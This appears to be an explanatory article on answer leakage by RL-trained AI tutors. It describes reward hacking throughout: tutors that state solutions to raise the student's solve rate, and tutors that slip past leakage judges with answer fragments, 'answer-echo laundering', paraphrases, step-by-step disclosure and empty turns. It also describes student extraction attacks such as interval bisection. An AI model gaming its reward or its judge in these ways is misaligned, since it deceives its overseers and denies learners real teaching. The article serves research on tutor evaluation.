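# Answer leakage in AI tutors trained with penalties for revealing solutions

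## Why a tutor rewarded for student success gives away answers

An AI tutor is a language model that helps a student through a problem in conversation by asking questions, giving hints and correcting mistakes. Answer leakage occurs when the tutor gives away the solution, or so much of it that the student has no real step left to work out. Tutors built on general-purpose language models do this often, and *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) attributes it to how developers train these models. In much of the text used in the first stage of training, the answer comes directly after the question. A later stage uses human ratings, which favour replies that are immediately useful, so asking a question whose value becomes clear only several turns later tends to lower the model's reward.

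Telling a model not to give away answers only partly works. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o still gave away the solution in 35.2% of dialogues when prompted to behave like a tutor. In the same study, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, leaked solutions in 29.3% of dialogues before fine-tuning and in 36.0% after it was fine-tuned to imitate dialogues that automatic judges had accepted as good tutoring.

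In reinforcement learning, a model acts, a program scores the outcome, and training shifts the model towards whatever scored well. This looks attractive for tutoring because the program can score a whole dialogue by what the student can do at the end, so a question asked in the second turn can be rewarded if it helps the student succeed by the tenth. But stating the answer usually gets the same reward with much less effort.

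### Training against a simulated student

The model being trained, called the tutor policy, chooses the tutor's next message based on the dialogue so far. Training it requires many dialogues. One run by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used about 16,000, eight on each of about 2,000 problems, and took 48 hours and about $400 of computing. Getting that many conversations from real students so quickly would be impractical, so a second language model plays the student.

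This simulated student is Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and it stays fixed throughout. The tutor starts out as Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size from Alibaba. The problems come from BigMath, a large collection of mathematics questions, with 10,000 used for training and 500 for testing. Each has a single numerical answer and is hard but not impossible for the student, which had solved it in between 1% and 60% of 64 attempts. On average, the student solves 25% of these problems by itself, and the untrained tutor solves 66%.

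A rollout is one complete simulated dialogue. For some problems, the student starts with an attempt, which may be right, wrong or partly right. For the others, the tutor starts by prompting the student for an attempt. The two models then alternate until the tutor ends the conversation or they reach 16 turns in total. After the dialogue ends, the program computes a single numerical reward for all of it, rather than scoring each message.

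Macina and colleagues, who use the same fixed Llama student, argue that its errors are real failures, whereas a strong model prompted to act confused only acts out its mistakes and then learns unnaturally well. A fixed student also rules out one kind of cheating, since training cannot make it easier to teach. However, it does not learn in the ordinary sense. Its weights do not change, so what it "knows" after a dialogue is only what the text in its context enables it to do. Macina and colleagues acknowledge that it also lacks a human learner's working memory, moods and developmental misconceptions.

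*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Multi-turn Student Outcomes with LLM Tutors* describes a method that learns which high-level move the tutor should make, rather than training it to write each message. The method chooses each move from a short description of the student's state, compressed from the dialogue. In simulated tutoring on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it improved students' long-term outcomes by 50% over prompted tutors. The motivation was again that a tutor optimised one turn at a time may give away answers.

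### Solve rate and solve-rate gain

To find out whether a dialogue helped, the program asks the student for several independent solutions and counts the correct ones. The solve rate is that count divided by the number of attempts:

solve rate = correct attempts / K

where K is the number of attempts, eight in the training runs of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues. A single attempt would be a poor measure, because a language model samples its words with some randomness and may solve a problem once and fail it the next time. The solve-rate gain is the solve rate after the dialogue minus the solve rate before it.

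In one problem from the data that Macina and colleagues built, m is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0, and the student must find m² − 2m + 1. Since m satisfies the equation, m² − 2m equals 7, so the student can add 1 to get 8 without working out m. Llama-3.1-8B had a solve rate of 0.375 on this problem without tutoring.

The numbers from here on are invented. Suppose a tutor spends several turns getting the student to notice that m² − 2m already appears in the equation, and the student then gets six of eight attempts right. The solve rate is 0.75 and the gain is 37.5 percentage points, which is good tutoring. If the tutor instead opens by writing that the answer is 8, the student copies it into all eight attempts. The solve rate is then 1 and the gain is 62.5 points, the highest that any dialogue about this problem can score.

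### How the training picks out the telling dialogues

The method that turns such scores into a changed model is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models to solve mathematics problems. The idea is simple. For each problem the current policy produces a group of outputs, here eight dialogues, and the program compares them with one another. Each gets an advantage:

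advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes dialogues with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Older methods train a second large model to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves the memory the second model would need. Because the advantage depends only on how an output compares with others from the same prompt, practitioners often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than older methods use, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

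Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues train with a reward that includes the student's solve rate after the dialogue, but their results report the gain over the solve rate before it. This difference doesn't matter within a group. All eight dialogues concern the same problem, so the student's earlier solve rate is the same for each, and subtracting the group average removes it.

In an invented group of eight dialogues on the problem about m, the tutor states the answer in two and guides the student with varying success in the other six.

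| Dialogue | Correct attempts out of 8 | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor states the answer (two dialogues) | 8 | 1.000 | +1.5 |
| Guided | 6 | 0.750 | +0.5 |
| Guided | 5 | 0.625 | 0.0 |
| Guided (two dialogues) | 4 | 0.500 | −0.5 |
| Guided | 3 | 0.375 | −1.0 |
| Guided | 2 | 0.250 | −1.5 |

The dialogues that state the answer score much higher, so training makes every word the tutor wrote in them more likely. Training also makes the guided dialogues with four correct attempts less likely, which is worse for anyone hoping to train a teacher. Those dialogues helped the student, raising the success rate from 0.375 to 0.5, but two others in the group did better by stating the answer.

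Training can reinforce telling the answer even if the tutor rarely does it at first. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B leaked in 29.3% of test dialogues, or two to three in an average group of eight, so few groups lack a leaking dialogue to reward. Once all eight dialogues on a problem state the correct answer, their rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. Training on that group then stops reinforcing telling but doesn't reverse it, because the group has no guided dialogue that could earn a higher reward.

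### Why the test favours telling

GRPO only amplifies behaviour that raises the reward, and giving away the answer raises it because of how the student is tested. The student attempts the same problem the tutor has just discussed. The test prompt contains the whole conversation, including the tutor's messages, followed by an instruction to write a complete solution with a final answer. If the answer appears anywhere in the conversation, the student can copy it.

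Guidance raises the tutor's reward only if the tutor finds out where the student is stuck and asks something useful about it, and the student, a weak model, then responds sensibly, does the algebra correctly and reproduces the reasoning in most of its eight attempts. If the tutor gives away the answer instead, it only has to solve the problem, and the student only has to copy a number. Macina and colleagues make the same criticism of this design, that once the tutor has written down the solution, the student can read it during the test, which maximizes the measured "learning gain". The simulated student is never tested later on other questions, as a human pupil would be, and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues themselves note that real learning calls for a delayed test of transfer.

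Their reward also includes a bonus of 0.1 when the tutor ends the conversation before the turn limit, which the designers added to discourage needlessly long dialogues. This may add a small incentive to give away answers, because a tutor can end the conversation sooner once it has given the full solution.

### The run without a penalty

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained one version of the tutor with student success as the main reward and no penalty for leaking solutions. Before training, the 7B model raised the student's solve rate on the 500 test problems by 11.3 points and gave away the solution in 29.3% of dialogues. After training, it raised the solve rate by 36.2 points and gave away the solution in 89.5%. Its teaching quality, as rated by a separately trained scorer that played no part in the reward, fell from −0.2 to −2.8.

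The tutor had instructions throughout not to reveal the answer, but in one published transcript it does so in its first message. The problem asks for the sum of all x for which (x² − 5x + 5) raised to the power (x² + 4x − 60) equals 1. In that message, the tutor greets the student, proposes to break the problem down together, lists the three ways a power can equal 1, solves each case, adds up the values and puts the total, 3, in a box.

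The two averages don't show exactly how much of the 36.2-point gain came from the tutor giving away answers, but a rough calculation suggests that most of it did. If the untrained tutor always gave its own answer and the student always copied it, the student's solve rate would rise from 25% to the tutor's 66%, a gain of about 41 points. The trained tutor achieved most of that gain. Only about one dialogue in ten was free of leaked answers, so those dialogues cannot account for much of the total.

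A high gain does not prove leakage, though. DeepSeek V3, a far larger model with no tutor training, reached a gain of 39.3 points while leaking in 46.6% of dialogues, and Qwen2.5-72B reached 38.7 points while leaking in 61.0%. A stronger model may help students more through explanation. The small tutor could in principle also have improved by teaching better, but it mostly learned to give away answers, which was easier.

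These results cover one simulated student and one subject, and the leakage percentages depend on the judgments of a language model, Gemma3-27B. It comes from a different family than the judge used in training, so the tutor is less likely to have learned to suit its particular biases. A difference of 60 percentage points is unlikely to be noise. The experiment involved no human students, who might respond differently.

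### The penalty and the assistance dilemma

The usual countermeasure is a leakage penalty. Another language model, the leakage judge, checks each finished dialogue, and the trainer subtracts a fixed amount from the reward if the judge flags the tutor for giving away the solution. If the penalty is large enough, a dialogue where the tutor gives the answer scores below one in the same group where the tutor guides the student to partial success.

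A tutor may still need to tell students some things. Macina and colleagues describe the difficulty using Koedinger and Aleven's 2007 term, the assistance dilemma, in which a student struggles with too little help but learns nothing with too much, because the tutor did the work. The term grew out of experiments with tutoring software that gave step-by-step feedback and hints on request, which left open how to balance giving and withholding information. Giving information ensures accuracy and saves time, while withholding it makes students produce their own solutions and draw on what they already know. A tutor can also withhold too much. LearnLM 2.0, Google's specialised tutoring model, leaked in only 0.9% of the test dialogues that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues ran, but it raised the solve rate by just 4.3 points. They suspect that it avoids leaking so strictly that it fails students who need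 more direct guidance. By contrast, a reward based only on the same-problem test favours giving help whether or not the student needs it.

The following sections cover the ways a tutor can give away a solution without stating it, the design of the judge, the strength of the penalty and alternatives to it, tests that hide the tutor's words, audits of trained tutors, and evidence from human learners.

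## How a tutor can hand over a solution without stating it

A leakage penalty depends on what the judge counts as giving the solution away. Stating the final answer obviously counts, but a tutor can do nearly all of the student's work without stating it. If the judge catches only stated answers, training favours this approach because it leads to almost the same solve rate as stating the answer and incurs no penalty.

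### Grades of disclosure

In the problem about m, the student must find m² − 2m + 1, given that m is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0. The short solution has four steps: write the equation in m, notice that the expression also contains m² − 2m, find the value of that part, and add 1. Noticing the shared part is the hard step. A student who misses it will probably use the quadratic formula, get m = 1 ± 2√2, and put that into the expression, which also gives 8 but with more chances to make a mistake.

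The invented tutor messages below disclose more and more of the solution.

| Tutor's message | Work left for the student |
|---|---|
| "What have you tried so far?" | Everything, including the choice of method |
| "What does it mean for m to be a root of this equation?" | Write the equation in m, notice the shared part, find its value, add 1 |
| "Compare the equation with the expression you need. What do you notice?" | Notice the shared part, find its value, add 1 |
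| "Substitute for m² − 2m instead of solving for m." | Find the value of m² − 2m, add 1 |
| "Since m² − 2m = 7, what is m² − 2m + 1?" | Replace two terms with 7, add 1 |
| "What is 7 + 1?" | One sum |
| "The answer is 8." | Copying |

If the tutor asks the student to compare the equation with the expression, the student still has to find the idea. Naming the substitution gives the idea away but leaves the student to make the substitution. Telling the student that m² − 2m = 7 is a near-complete hint, one that performs the decisive step and leaves only arithmetic or restating. The student can then answer "What is 7 + 1?" without knowing what a root is, so the tutor cannot tell from a correct reply whether the student could solve the problem.

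A worked analogous problem, meaning a full solution to a different problem with the same structure, is harder to classify. Suppose the tutor explains that if r is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0, then r² − 5r = 4, and so r² − 5r + 10 = 14. This discloses nothing about m, but the student now only has to match the two problems piece by piece and change the numbers. Matching them takes more thought than copying an answer, but the tutor has already supplied the idea of looking for an expression that appears in both the equation and the quantity to be found.

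The problem about r comes from the data of Macina and colleagues, who pair it with the problem about m to test whether the student can reuse the method on an unseen problem. Because both problems need the same steps, the problem about r suits this test, but its solution would also be a good template for the problem about m.

### Where existing definitions draw the line

Researchers disagree about how much a tutor can disclose before it counts as leakage. *MathDial* (2023), a collection of tutoring dialogues between human teachers and simulated students, uses the broad category "telling" for messages that reveal part of the solution, whether calculations or strategy, so naming the substitution would count. However, the teachers could correct arithmetic mistakes or let students use calculators, because the exercise focused on conceptual errors. The same reasoning applies to m. The problem isn't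 meant to teach 7 + 1, so a tutor that does the sum after the student has found the 7 takes away little of what the student was supposed to learn.

Under Macina and colleagues' rule, a tutor hands over the solution if it states the final answer in any form before the student has, if it names the key method, formula or substitution before the student has attempted anything, or if it lays out the complete path and leaves only arithmetic or restating. "Substitute for m² − 2m" is therefore leakage as an opening message but may be acceptable later. "What is 7 + 1?" is leakage at any point unless the student has already done the work that leads to it.

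*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI tutors teach students of different backgrounds equally well, uses a wider definition. It counts as leakage any key intermediate result that the student should have derived, and any part or rearrangement of the answer. For the problem 2 × 12, a tutor that offers "20 + 4" has leaked as much as one that gives 24. By this standard, "What is 7 + 1?" leaks twice, since 7 is an intermediate result and 7 + 1 is the answer in another form. The judge's instructions also cover hints so specific that only one next thought is possible.

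Kadir (2026), in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, defines leakage as disclosing the answer or a decisive calculation without authorisation, or constraining the student's search so much that the student no longer constructs the key step. In Kadir's system, the platform chooses one of five levels of disclosure for each reply:

- At the lowest level, the tutor may only draw out the student's next piece of reasoning.
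- One level up, it may point to a subgoal or a distinction but must withhold the decisive calculation.
- The middle level lets it state a concept without applying it to the problem, for example that a root satisfies its equation.
- The level above allows it to name a procedure, such as substituting for m² − 2m, and leave the student to carry it out.
- The highest level releases a worked answer, but only with permission from an instructor, an accessibility plan or the platform's policy. A student cannot unlock it by claiming to have permission.

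These definitions differ most on whether working through a similar problem counts as leakage. Zhao and colleagues tell their judge to count a worked example as leakage if its structure is identical to that of the student's problem. Macina and colleagues allow the tutor to demonstrate on a different example, and Kadir allows this when the platform authorises it. *UCO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trains tutors with a reward after every turn, includes five kinds of hint, the most supportive of which is a complete solution to a similar problem.

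The definition of leakage can change the measured rate a great deal. Before any tutor training, Qwen2.5-7B leaked in 29.3% of dialogues in the evaluation by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues and in 92.9% in the one by Macina and colleagues. Both evaluations used problems from the same collection, but they also differed in the judge model, the tutor's instructions and the maximum length of a dialogue, so the definition probably explains only part of the gap. Still, comparing leakage rates across studies requires first comparing the rules each study used to identify leakage.

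### Funneling and focusing

Teachers faced this difficulty long before language models. *Automatic Generation of Socratic Subquestions for Teaching Math Word Problems* (2022) summarises two patterns of interaction in mathematics classrooms that the education researcher Terry Wood described in 1994. In funneling, the teacher uses leading questions to guide students to a solution procedure chosen in advance. In focusing, the teacher draws their attention to the critical aspects of the problem.

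A tutor could funnel a student through the problem about m in three questions. It asks what m² − 2m − 7 equals, and the student replies 0. It asks what m² − 2m must then be, and the student replies 7. It asks for the result of adding 1, and the student replies 8. The student did all three small calculations correctly, and the tutor didn't state any of the results. But the tutor decided which equation to write, which part to isolate and what to do with it.

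A focusing tutor would instead ask the student to compare the equation with the expression. The student might reply that both contain m², which is true but not enough. The tutor could then ask whether they share anything more. This takes longer and may fail, but if it works, the student has found the idea that makes the problem easy.

*Questioning Our Patterns of Questioning* (Herbel-Eisenmann and Breyfogle, 2005) describes funneling as a common form of interaction that limits students' responses. The teacher often repeats a cycle of asking a question, hearing a student's answer and evaluating it. Students can do well in this cycle by guessing what the teacher has in mind.

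Macina and colleagues' scoring rule requires the judge to treat a question as a statement if it names, presupposes or performs the key step. For example, asking a student "What do you get when you factor out x?" reveals that they should factor out x.

Not everyone treats funneling as a fault. *Automatic Generation of Socratic Subquestions for Teaching Math Word Problems* compares its approach, in which each subquestion is directed at an important concept, to funneling. A stuck student may need a narrow question, and there is no sharp boundary between a narrow question and a leading one.

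One transcript that Wei and colleagues publish as a success shows how hard it is to distinguish a hint from a leaked solution. The problem concerns a function with f(x + 1) = −f(x), and a key step is discovering that the function repeats every 2 units. Their trained tutor points out that the equation describes what happens when the input increases by 1, and asks, "What about increasing by 2?" The student then does the algebra to derive f(x + 2) = f(x) without further help, but the idea of trying 2 came from the tutor. The tutor's question could reasonably count as leakage or as a good hint, depending on how strict the judge is.

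### Before and after the student's attempt

The same sentence can be leakage or ordinary feedback, depending on what came before it. A tutor that opens with "m² − 2m is 7" has done the decisive step for the student. But if the student has just written m² − 2m = 7 and asks whether that is right, the tutor can say the same sentence to confirm the student's work.

Zhao and colleagues had annotators first check whether the student had stated the content in an earlier turn. If so, the tutor hadn't leaked it. Macina and colleagues apply the same principle to final answers and also let the tutor name a method once the student has made an attempt. An attempt can be a proposed method, a written step, a guess or a description of a dead end, but asking "how do I do this?" does not count.

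A tutor can give more help after an attempt because the student has already chosen a method. A student who tried the quadratic formula and got lost among the square roots has a specific difficulty, and the hint "try substituting for m² − 2m" addresses it. If the tutor gives the same hint before any attempt, the student no longer has to choose a method, which is the skill the problem was meant to exercise.

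A judge needs the whole dialogue in order, including the student's turns, and a sensible standard for what the student has contributed. Under the rule used by Macina and colleagues, a guess counts as an attempt, so a tutor could ask the student for a quick guess and then name the method whatever the reply. They do not report a tutor doing this, and the possibility is only an inference from their rule.

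### Answer fragments and answer echo

An answer fragment is a piece of the solution phrased as a question, such as "2+3=?". Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues report that tutors trained with a low penalty often used such fragments or stated solutions outright, but they do not report how often each happened.

Fragments raise the solve rate because the simulated student can almost always add 7 and 1, and once it has replied "8", it can copy that number into all its test attempts. Each fragment also removes a step where the student might have made a mistake. A tutor that breaks a solution into enough fragments can get a weak student to the answer without the student understanding any of the solution.

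A judge may pass such a dialogue because it looks like good tutoring, with short messages, plenty of questions and a student who keeps answering. Zhao and colleagues found a related error in their own judge. A tutor asked a chemistry student to recall why a certain fluid is called supercritical, then gave the reason in the next sentence. The human annotators saw that the tutor had answered its own question, but the judge still credited the tutor with giving the student something to work out. This error occurred in one turn and affected the scores for scaffolding and for giving the student a next task, not the score for leakage. A judge that makes the same mistake about leakage would miss many fragments of a solution.

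Answer echo occurs when the tutor states the answer and asks the student to repeat it. Macina and colleagues saw this while developing their system and called it "answer-echo laundering". They do not report how common it was or which version of the reward produced it.

How much the tutor gains from an echo depends on the test. When the student can see the whole conversation, it can copy the answer from the tutor's own message, so the echo mainly makes the dialogue look better to a judge. If the test hides the tutor's messages, the student can copy only from its own turns, so the tutor gains by getting the answer into them. If the test uses a new problem, an echoed number is useless, since the answer is 8 for the problem about m but 14 for the one about r. An echoed explanation could still help. A student that has repeated that m² − 2m equals 7 because m satisfies its equation has written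 down steps it can reuse for r.

When a student only repeats the tutor's solution, a judge can mistake the exchange for successful tutoring, because both end with the student giving the right answer and the tutor confirming it. The judge has to check who gave the answer first to tell them apart. Wei and colleagues point out that a reward based only on correct student answers cannot make this distinction, because it is the same whether the student understands the solution or just repeats it.

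### Solutions spread over turns or put in other words

A tutor can also reveal a complete solution one step at a time. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' judge instructions forbid revealing all the key steps "in a single message" without involving the student. A tutor that reveals one step per message and asks a small question after each does not break this rule as worded, though a careful judge might still reject it for walking through the whole solution.

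GPT-4o does something close to this in a transcript from Wei and colleagues. The student is told that f(x + 1) = −f(x) and that f(x) = (1/2)^x for −1 ≤ x < 0, and must find f(log₂ 8). GPT-4o first points out that f(log₂ 8) is f(3). Over its next few turns, it states that f(3) = f(1), f(1) = −f(0), and f(0) = −f(−1). The student works out that f(−1) = 2, and later changes a sign to get f(1) = 2. GPT-4o then asks for the final answer, which is also 2. None of its earlier messages contains the full solution, but together they supply nearly every step.

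The student has the full conversation during the test, so a solution revealed in parts over ten messages is as useful as one complete explanation. A judge that scores each message separately would miss that the messages together reveal the solution.

Kadir tested how well a tutor withheld answers from learners who were trying to extract them. With no filter on the tutor's replies, at least two of three judge models found leakage in 22 of 320 single-message attacks (6.9%) and in 20 of 160 attacks that adapted over several turns (12.5%). One of the multi-turn attacks, interval bisection, succeeded in 7 of 40 cases. It repeatedly narrows the range in which the answer could lie, for example by asking whether the number is above or below 10. Each reply reveals little, but enough replies together identify the answer.

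GPT-4o was told to act as a tutor but wasn't trained as one, and in Kadir's experiment the pressure came from the learner. Neither case shows that a leakage penalty taught a tutor to spread out its disclosures. The claim that trained tutors evade the penalty this way is therefore an inference from the reward, though a fairly safe one because fragments do appear in training.

A tutor could also evade a check for leaked answers by paraphrasing the answer, though this is an inference. If a program rejects any message containing "8", the tutor can write "one more than seven", "two cubed" or "the number of sides on an octagon". The student can still work out the number and use it in the test, so the reward stays high.

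Kadir's experiments show that a rule-based check for leaks can fail badly. The checker looked for the answer, numbers derived from it, equations, decisive operations and signs of encoding. After Kadir revised its rules to fit 200 examples, it classified all of them correctly, but it caught none of the 100 leaks in a new set of 200 examples that tested encoded answers. A language-model verifier missed 17 of those leaks.

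Dinucu-Jianu et al. and Macina et al. both use language models as judges, so their tutors probably gain less from rewording an answer than they would if they were checked against a list of banned words. A developer who puts such a list into the reward should expect the tutor to learn to reveal answers without using those words.

### Worked analogous problems

No one appears to have documented a trained tutor using worked analogous problems to avoid a leakage penalty. Dinucu-Jianu et al., Macina et al. and Wei et al. all publish example dialogues, but none of the dialogues contains such a problem. The concern is inferred from the reward and from gaps in some judges' rules.

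If the test repeats the tutored problem and the student can still see the conversation, the solution to the problem about r is almost as useful as the solution to the problem about m. The student can follow the demonstration line by line and change the numbers, which language models generally do well. The tutor's messages contain neither the answer 8 nor any of the tutored problem's intermediate values, so the judge should accept the demonstration under the rule that Macina and colleagues use. Their instructions even suggest a demonstration if the student has genuinely tried and cannot produce any attempt.

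Their own test offers some protection because it hides the tutor's messages and uses a problem the tutor has never seen. To gain from the demonstration, the student must apply the method to m in its own words and then reuse what it wrote. It is then hard to say whether the tutor has exploited the reward or taught the student, since a human teacher might do the same.

There is also weak evidence that training did not push their tutor in this direction. On a separate set of simulated dialogues, explanations fell from 18.5% of the 27B tutor's moves before training to 3.9% afterwards, while guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%. If worked examples count as explanations, the trained tutor can't have used many. A different reward could easily have another effect, particularly a reward based on testing the student on the tutored problem itself.

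### Empty turns

A tutor can avoid the penalty by contributing nothing. Penalising leakage can cause this behaviour, which is not itself leakage but makes a tutor's leakage rate look better than it should. Macina and colleagues observed it during development, when tutors produced turns without content and were credited with whatever improvement the student made unaided.

Such improvement is possible because the student works on the problem during the dialogue. Its earlier attempts stay in its context, and it can correct or reuse them in the test. Macina and colleagues measure gain as a share of the possible improvement, so a gain of 1 means the student's solve rate rose to 100%. Two tutors that handed over the solution in 83% and 93% of dialogues still achieved gains of 0.13 and 0.14 on new problems with all the tutors' messages hidden. Macina and colleagues conclude that much of the gain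 comes from the student's own attempts. Some of it may come from the student restating what the tutor said.

A technical fault gives another rough idea of how much a student can gain when the tutor says little. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model without tutor training, often used up its word budget on private reasoning, and 70% of its turns reached the student empty. It still achieved a gain of 0.10, which would take a student from 6 correct attempts out of 16 to about 7. The model leaked in only 17% of dialogues, but Macina and colleagues warn against comparing that figure with other tutors' rates, because an empty turn cannot leak.

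The reward for silence is small, but GRPO only compares dialogues within a group. If most of the tutor's other dialogues on a problem leak the solution and lose reward, an empty one can score above the group's average, and training then makes it more likely. A judge that checks only for disclosed content won't penalize the empty dialogue.

### The calculator-key dialogue

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues print a dialogue that combines a near-complete hint with an answer echo, and the answer is wrong. They present it as a good example of a tutor that guides the student without directly giving the answer. The tutor was trained with a penalty weight (λ) of 0.75, so a dialogue loses 0.75 of reward if the judge rejects it, on a scale where a perfect solve rate earns 1.

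In the problem, someone means to press the x² key on a calculator but presses √x by mistake and gets 9. The student must find what the result should have been. The number entered was 81, because its square root is 9, so the correct result is 81² = 6561.

The tutor begins well by asking what the student can tell about the original number from the result of 9. The student replies that it must be a perfect square, because taking the square root of a perfect square gives back the original number. The tutor praises this reply, although only the conclusion is right. The reason is false because the square root of 81 is 9, not 81.

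The tutor then tells Sam that the original number must be 9² and asks for the value of 9². The tutor has now undone the square root for Sam, which was the first real step in the problem. Sam only has to multiply 9 by 9, and replies 81.

Sam has found the number the person entered but still needs to square it. Before he does, the tutor tells him that the correct answer would have been 81. It adds that "we're not giving the answer away" and that it wants Sam to work it out, then asks what the answer should have been. Sam repeats 81, and the tutor congratulates him on figuring it out on his own.

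The tutor leaves out the last step of the problem and teaches Sam that the number entered and its square are the same. This would be a plain case of answer echo if 81 were correct, but the correct answer is 6561. The same paper includes another dialogue on this problem, in which DeepSeek V3 reaches the correct answer, as a bad example because the model solves everything for the student.

If the answer in the training data is correct, a student that repeats 81 on its test gets no credit, so the tutor would earn little or no reward for student success from a dialogue like this. The tutor gives away its answer anyway, which suggests it has learned to do so as a general habit, whether or not the answer is right.

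The mistake could also hide the leak from a program that searches for the correct answer, 6561, because that number never appears in the conversation. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues do not publish a judge's verdict on this dialogue. Their evaluation judge found leakage in 10.6% of this tutor's test dialogues, but the true rate is higher if the judge misses leaks like this one.

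## Building the judge that triggers the penalty

If a leakage judge misses a leak, the dialogue keeps its full reward and training reinforces that kind of leak. A false alarm penalizes the tutor for good teaching. Existing judges range from a single line of code to a language model that reads the whole transcript several times. More elaborate judges can catch more kinds of leak, but their verdicts are harder to predict.

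### Searching for the exact answer

The simplest judge is a program that looks for the correct answer in the tutor's message. *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (Tonga, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2025) used one to check hints, though not to train a tutor. The tutor models received a school word problem, a student model's wrong solution and the correct answer, and had to write a hint without revealing the answer. The program flagged a hint if the answer appeared in it as a separate number. If the answer was 8, it would flag "you should get 8" but not 18 or 8.5.

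The larger of their two tutor models, LLaMA-3.3-70B, leaked in at most 2.2% of cases by this measure. The smaller, LLaMA-3.1-8B, reached 8.3% in one setting with Bengali, Thai, Telugu and Swahili. These percentages understate how often a hint contained the answer, because Tonga and colleagues divided by all problems, including those the student solved without a hint.

They acknowledge that this kind of matching produces some false positives. In the problem about m from the earlier sections, where the answer is 8, the program would flag a tutor that says "look again at line 8" or confirms the 8 a student has just found. It would miss any paraphrase of the answer, and also the near-complete hint "Since m² − 2m = 7, what is m² − 2m + 1?" If the program skips every number next to a decimal point, to avoid matching 8.5, it may also skip the 8 in "The answer is 8." because a full stop is the same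 character.

An exact match costs almost nothing and always gives the same verdict, so it is a sensible first check, though not a sufficient one.

### Keyword lists

In science, the answer is often an idea rather than a number, so a program can look for the words that express it. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Direct Answering*, did this for HeuristicEdu, a method for training tutors to teach science to Chinese primary-school children. For each question they listed the core terms that the child should discover, such as "photosynthesis" for a question about plant growth. They then scored how directly each tutor message gave the idea away:

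directness = listed terms that the tutor introduces / all terms on the list

A term does not count as introduced if the student used it in the preceding message. Suppose the list for "Why do plants need sunlight?" has four terms: photosynthesis, chlorophyll, glucose and carbon dioxide. A reply that uses the first two terms scores 2/4, or 0.5. If the student had asked why photosynthesis needs chlorophyll, the same reply would score 0. Without this rule, the tutor would lose reward for using the student's own words.

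The correction covers only one message, though. If the child mentions chlorophyll and then asks about something else, a tutor that returns to chlorophyll later is scored as if it had introduced the term. The printed formula for evaluating finished tutors omits the correction. It counts a dialogue as successful only if the child states the concept and the tutor never uses a listed term, so a tutor that replies "Yes, photosynthesis!" to a child who has just said the word would fail. Comparing the tutor's words with all the child's earlier messages would fix both problems.

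Dividing by the length of the list also means that a longer list shrinks the penalty for using the one term that reveals the whole answer, from a quarter of the maximum on a list of four to a tenth on a list of ten. And the tutor can reveal the answer without using any listed term by saying that plants use light to make their own food from air and water.

Keyword lists are less suited to mathematics, where the decisive step is often a relation such as m² − 2m = 7 rather than a technical term. Even in science, Wang and colleagues got better results when they left the keyword penalty out of the training reward.

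### A number filter followed by a language model

A language model can remove some of the false alarms that an exact match produces. In *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026) used digit matching to find messages that contained the final answer, then had Llama-3.1-70B decide whether each one leaked it. They checked the student's messages in the same two stages, but with separate instructions that counted a correct answer even if the student was unsure of it. The dialogue ended as soon as either side gave the answer, so a tutor confirming an answer that the student had found first could not count as a leak.

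The filter saves many calls to the model and narrows the question the model has to answer. But the model receives only the messages that the filter flags, so it can't catch a leak that the filter missed.

One of their published dialogues shows both the strength and the weakness of this design. The student has to work out how many years it takes to reduce a collection of 3,500 cars to 500 by giving away 50 a year (the answer is 60). The tutor does the subtraction itself, tells the student to divide 3,000 by 50, and asks for the result. The filter would pass these messages because they don't contain the number 60, even though they leave the student only one division to do. Later the tutor writes "50 times 60 is 3000" and asks the student to find a mistake. Digit matching flags this message, and the model then has to classify it as a leak, because the student can read the answer off the multiplication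 even though the tutor doesn't label it.

The researchers revised the judge's instructions until its verdicts agreed well with those of two human annotators. They report an average Cohen's kappa of 0.88 for student messages and 0.81 for tutor messages, on 30 examples each. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. If half the examples were leaks, a kappa of 0.81 would mean the same verdict on about 27 of 30.

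### A judge that reads the whole dialogue

To catch a hint that leaves the student only "7 + 1" to work out, the judge has to distinguish the tutor's work from the student's. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B the complete dialogue and asked whether the tutor guided the student properly or revealed too much too early. The instructions include two acceptable and two unacceptable examples. In one acceptable example, a student asks how to integrate x·e^(2x), the tutor asks which technique suits a product, and the student suggests integration by parts. In one unacceptable example, a student asks for the limit of sin(5x)/x as x approaches 0, and the tutor immediately replies that it is 5. The judge writes its reasoning before its decision.

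The tutor may confirm that the student's reasoning is right, correct mistakes and explain a point in more detail if the student doesn't understand it. The instructions forbid giving the full answer upfront or in the first message, revealing all the key steps in one message without involving the student, and walking through the whole solution without engaging the student "meaningfully".

These prohibitions mostly concern disclosing the answer early or in a single message. If the tutor asks five questions and then states the answer in its sixth message, it doesn't clearly break any of them. The judge could still reject the dialogue under the general instruction about revealing too much, but it would have to set the threshold itself. It might count a student who has replied "7" and "8" along the way as engaged.

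The published instructions include a place for the conversation but not for the correct answer, so the judge has to work through the problem itself to detect that "one more than seven" gives the answer away, or that 7 is the decisive intermediate result. This is hard for a 14B model, which the researchers also compressed to reduce the computing power it needs.

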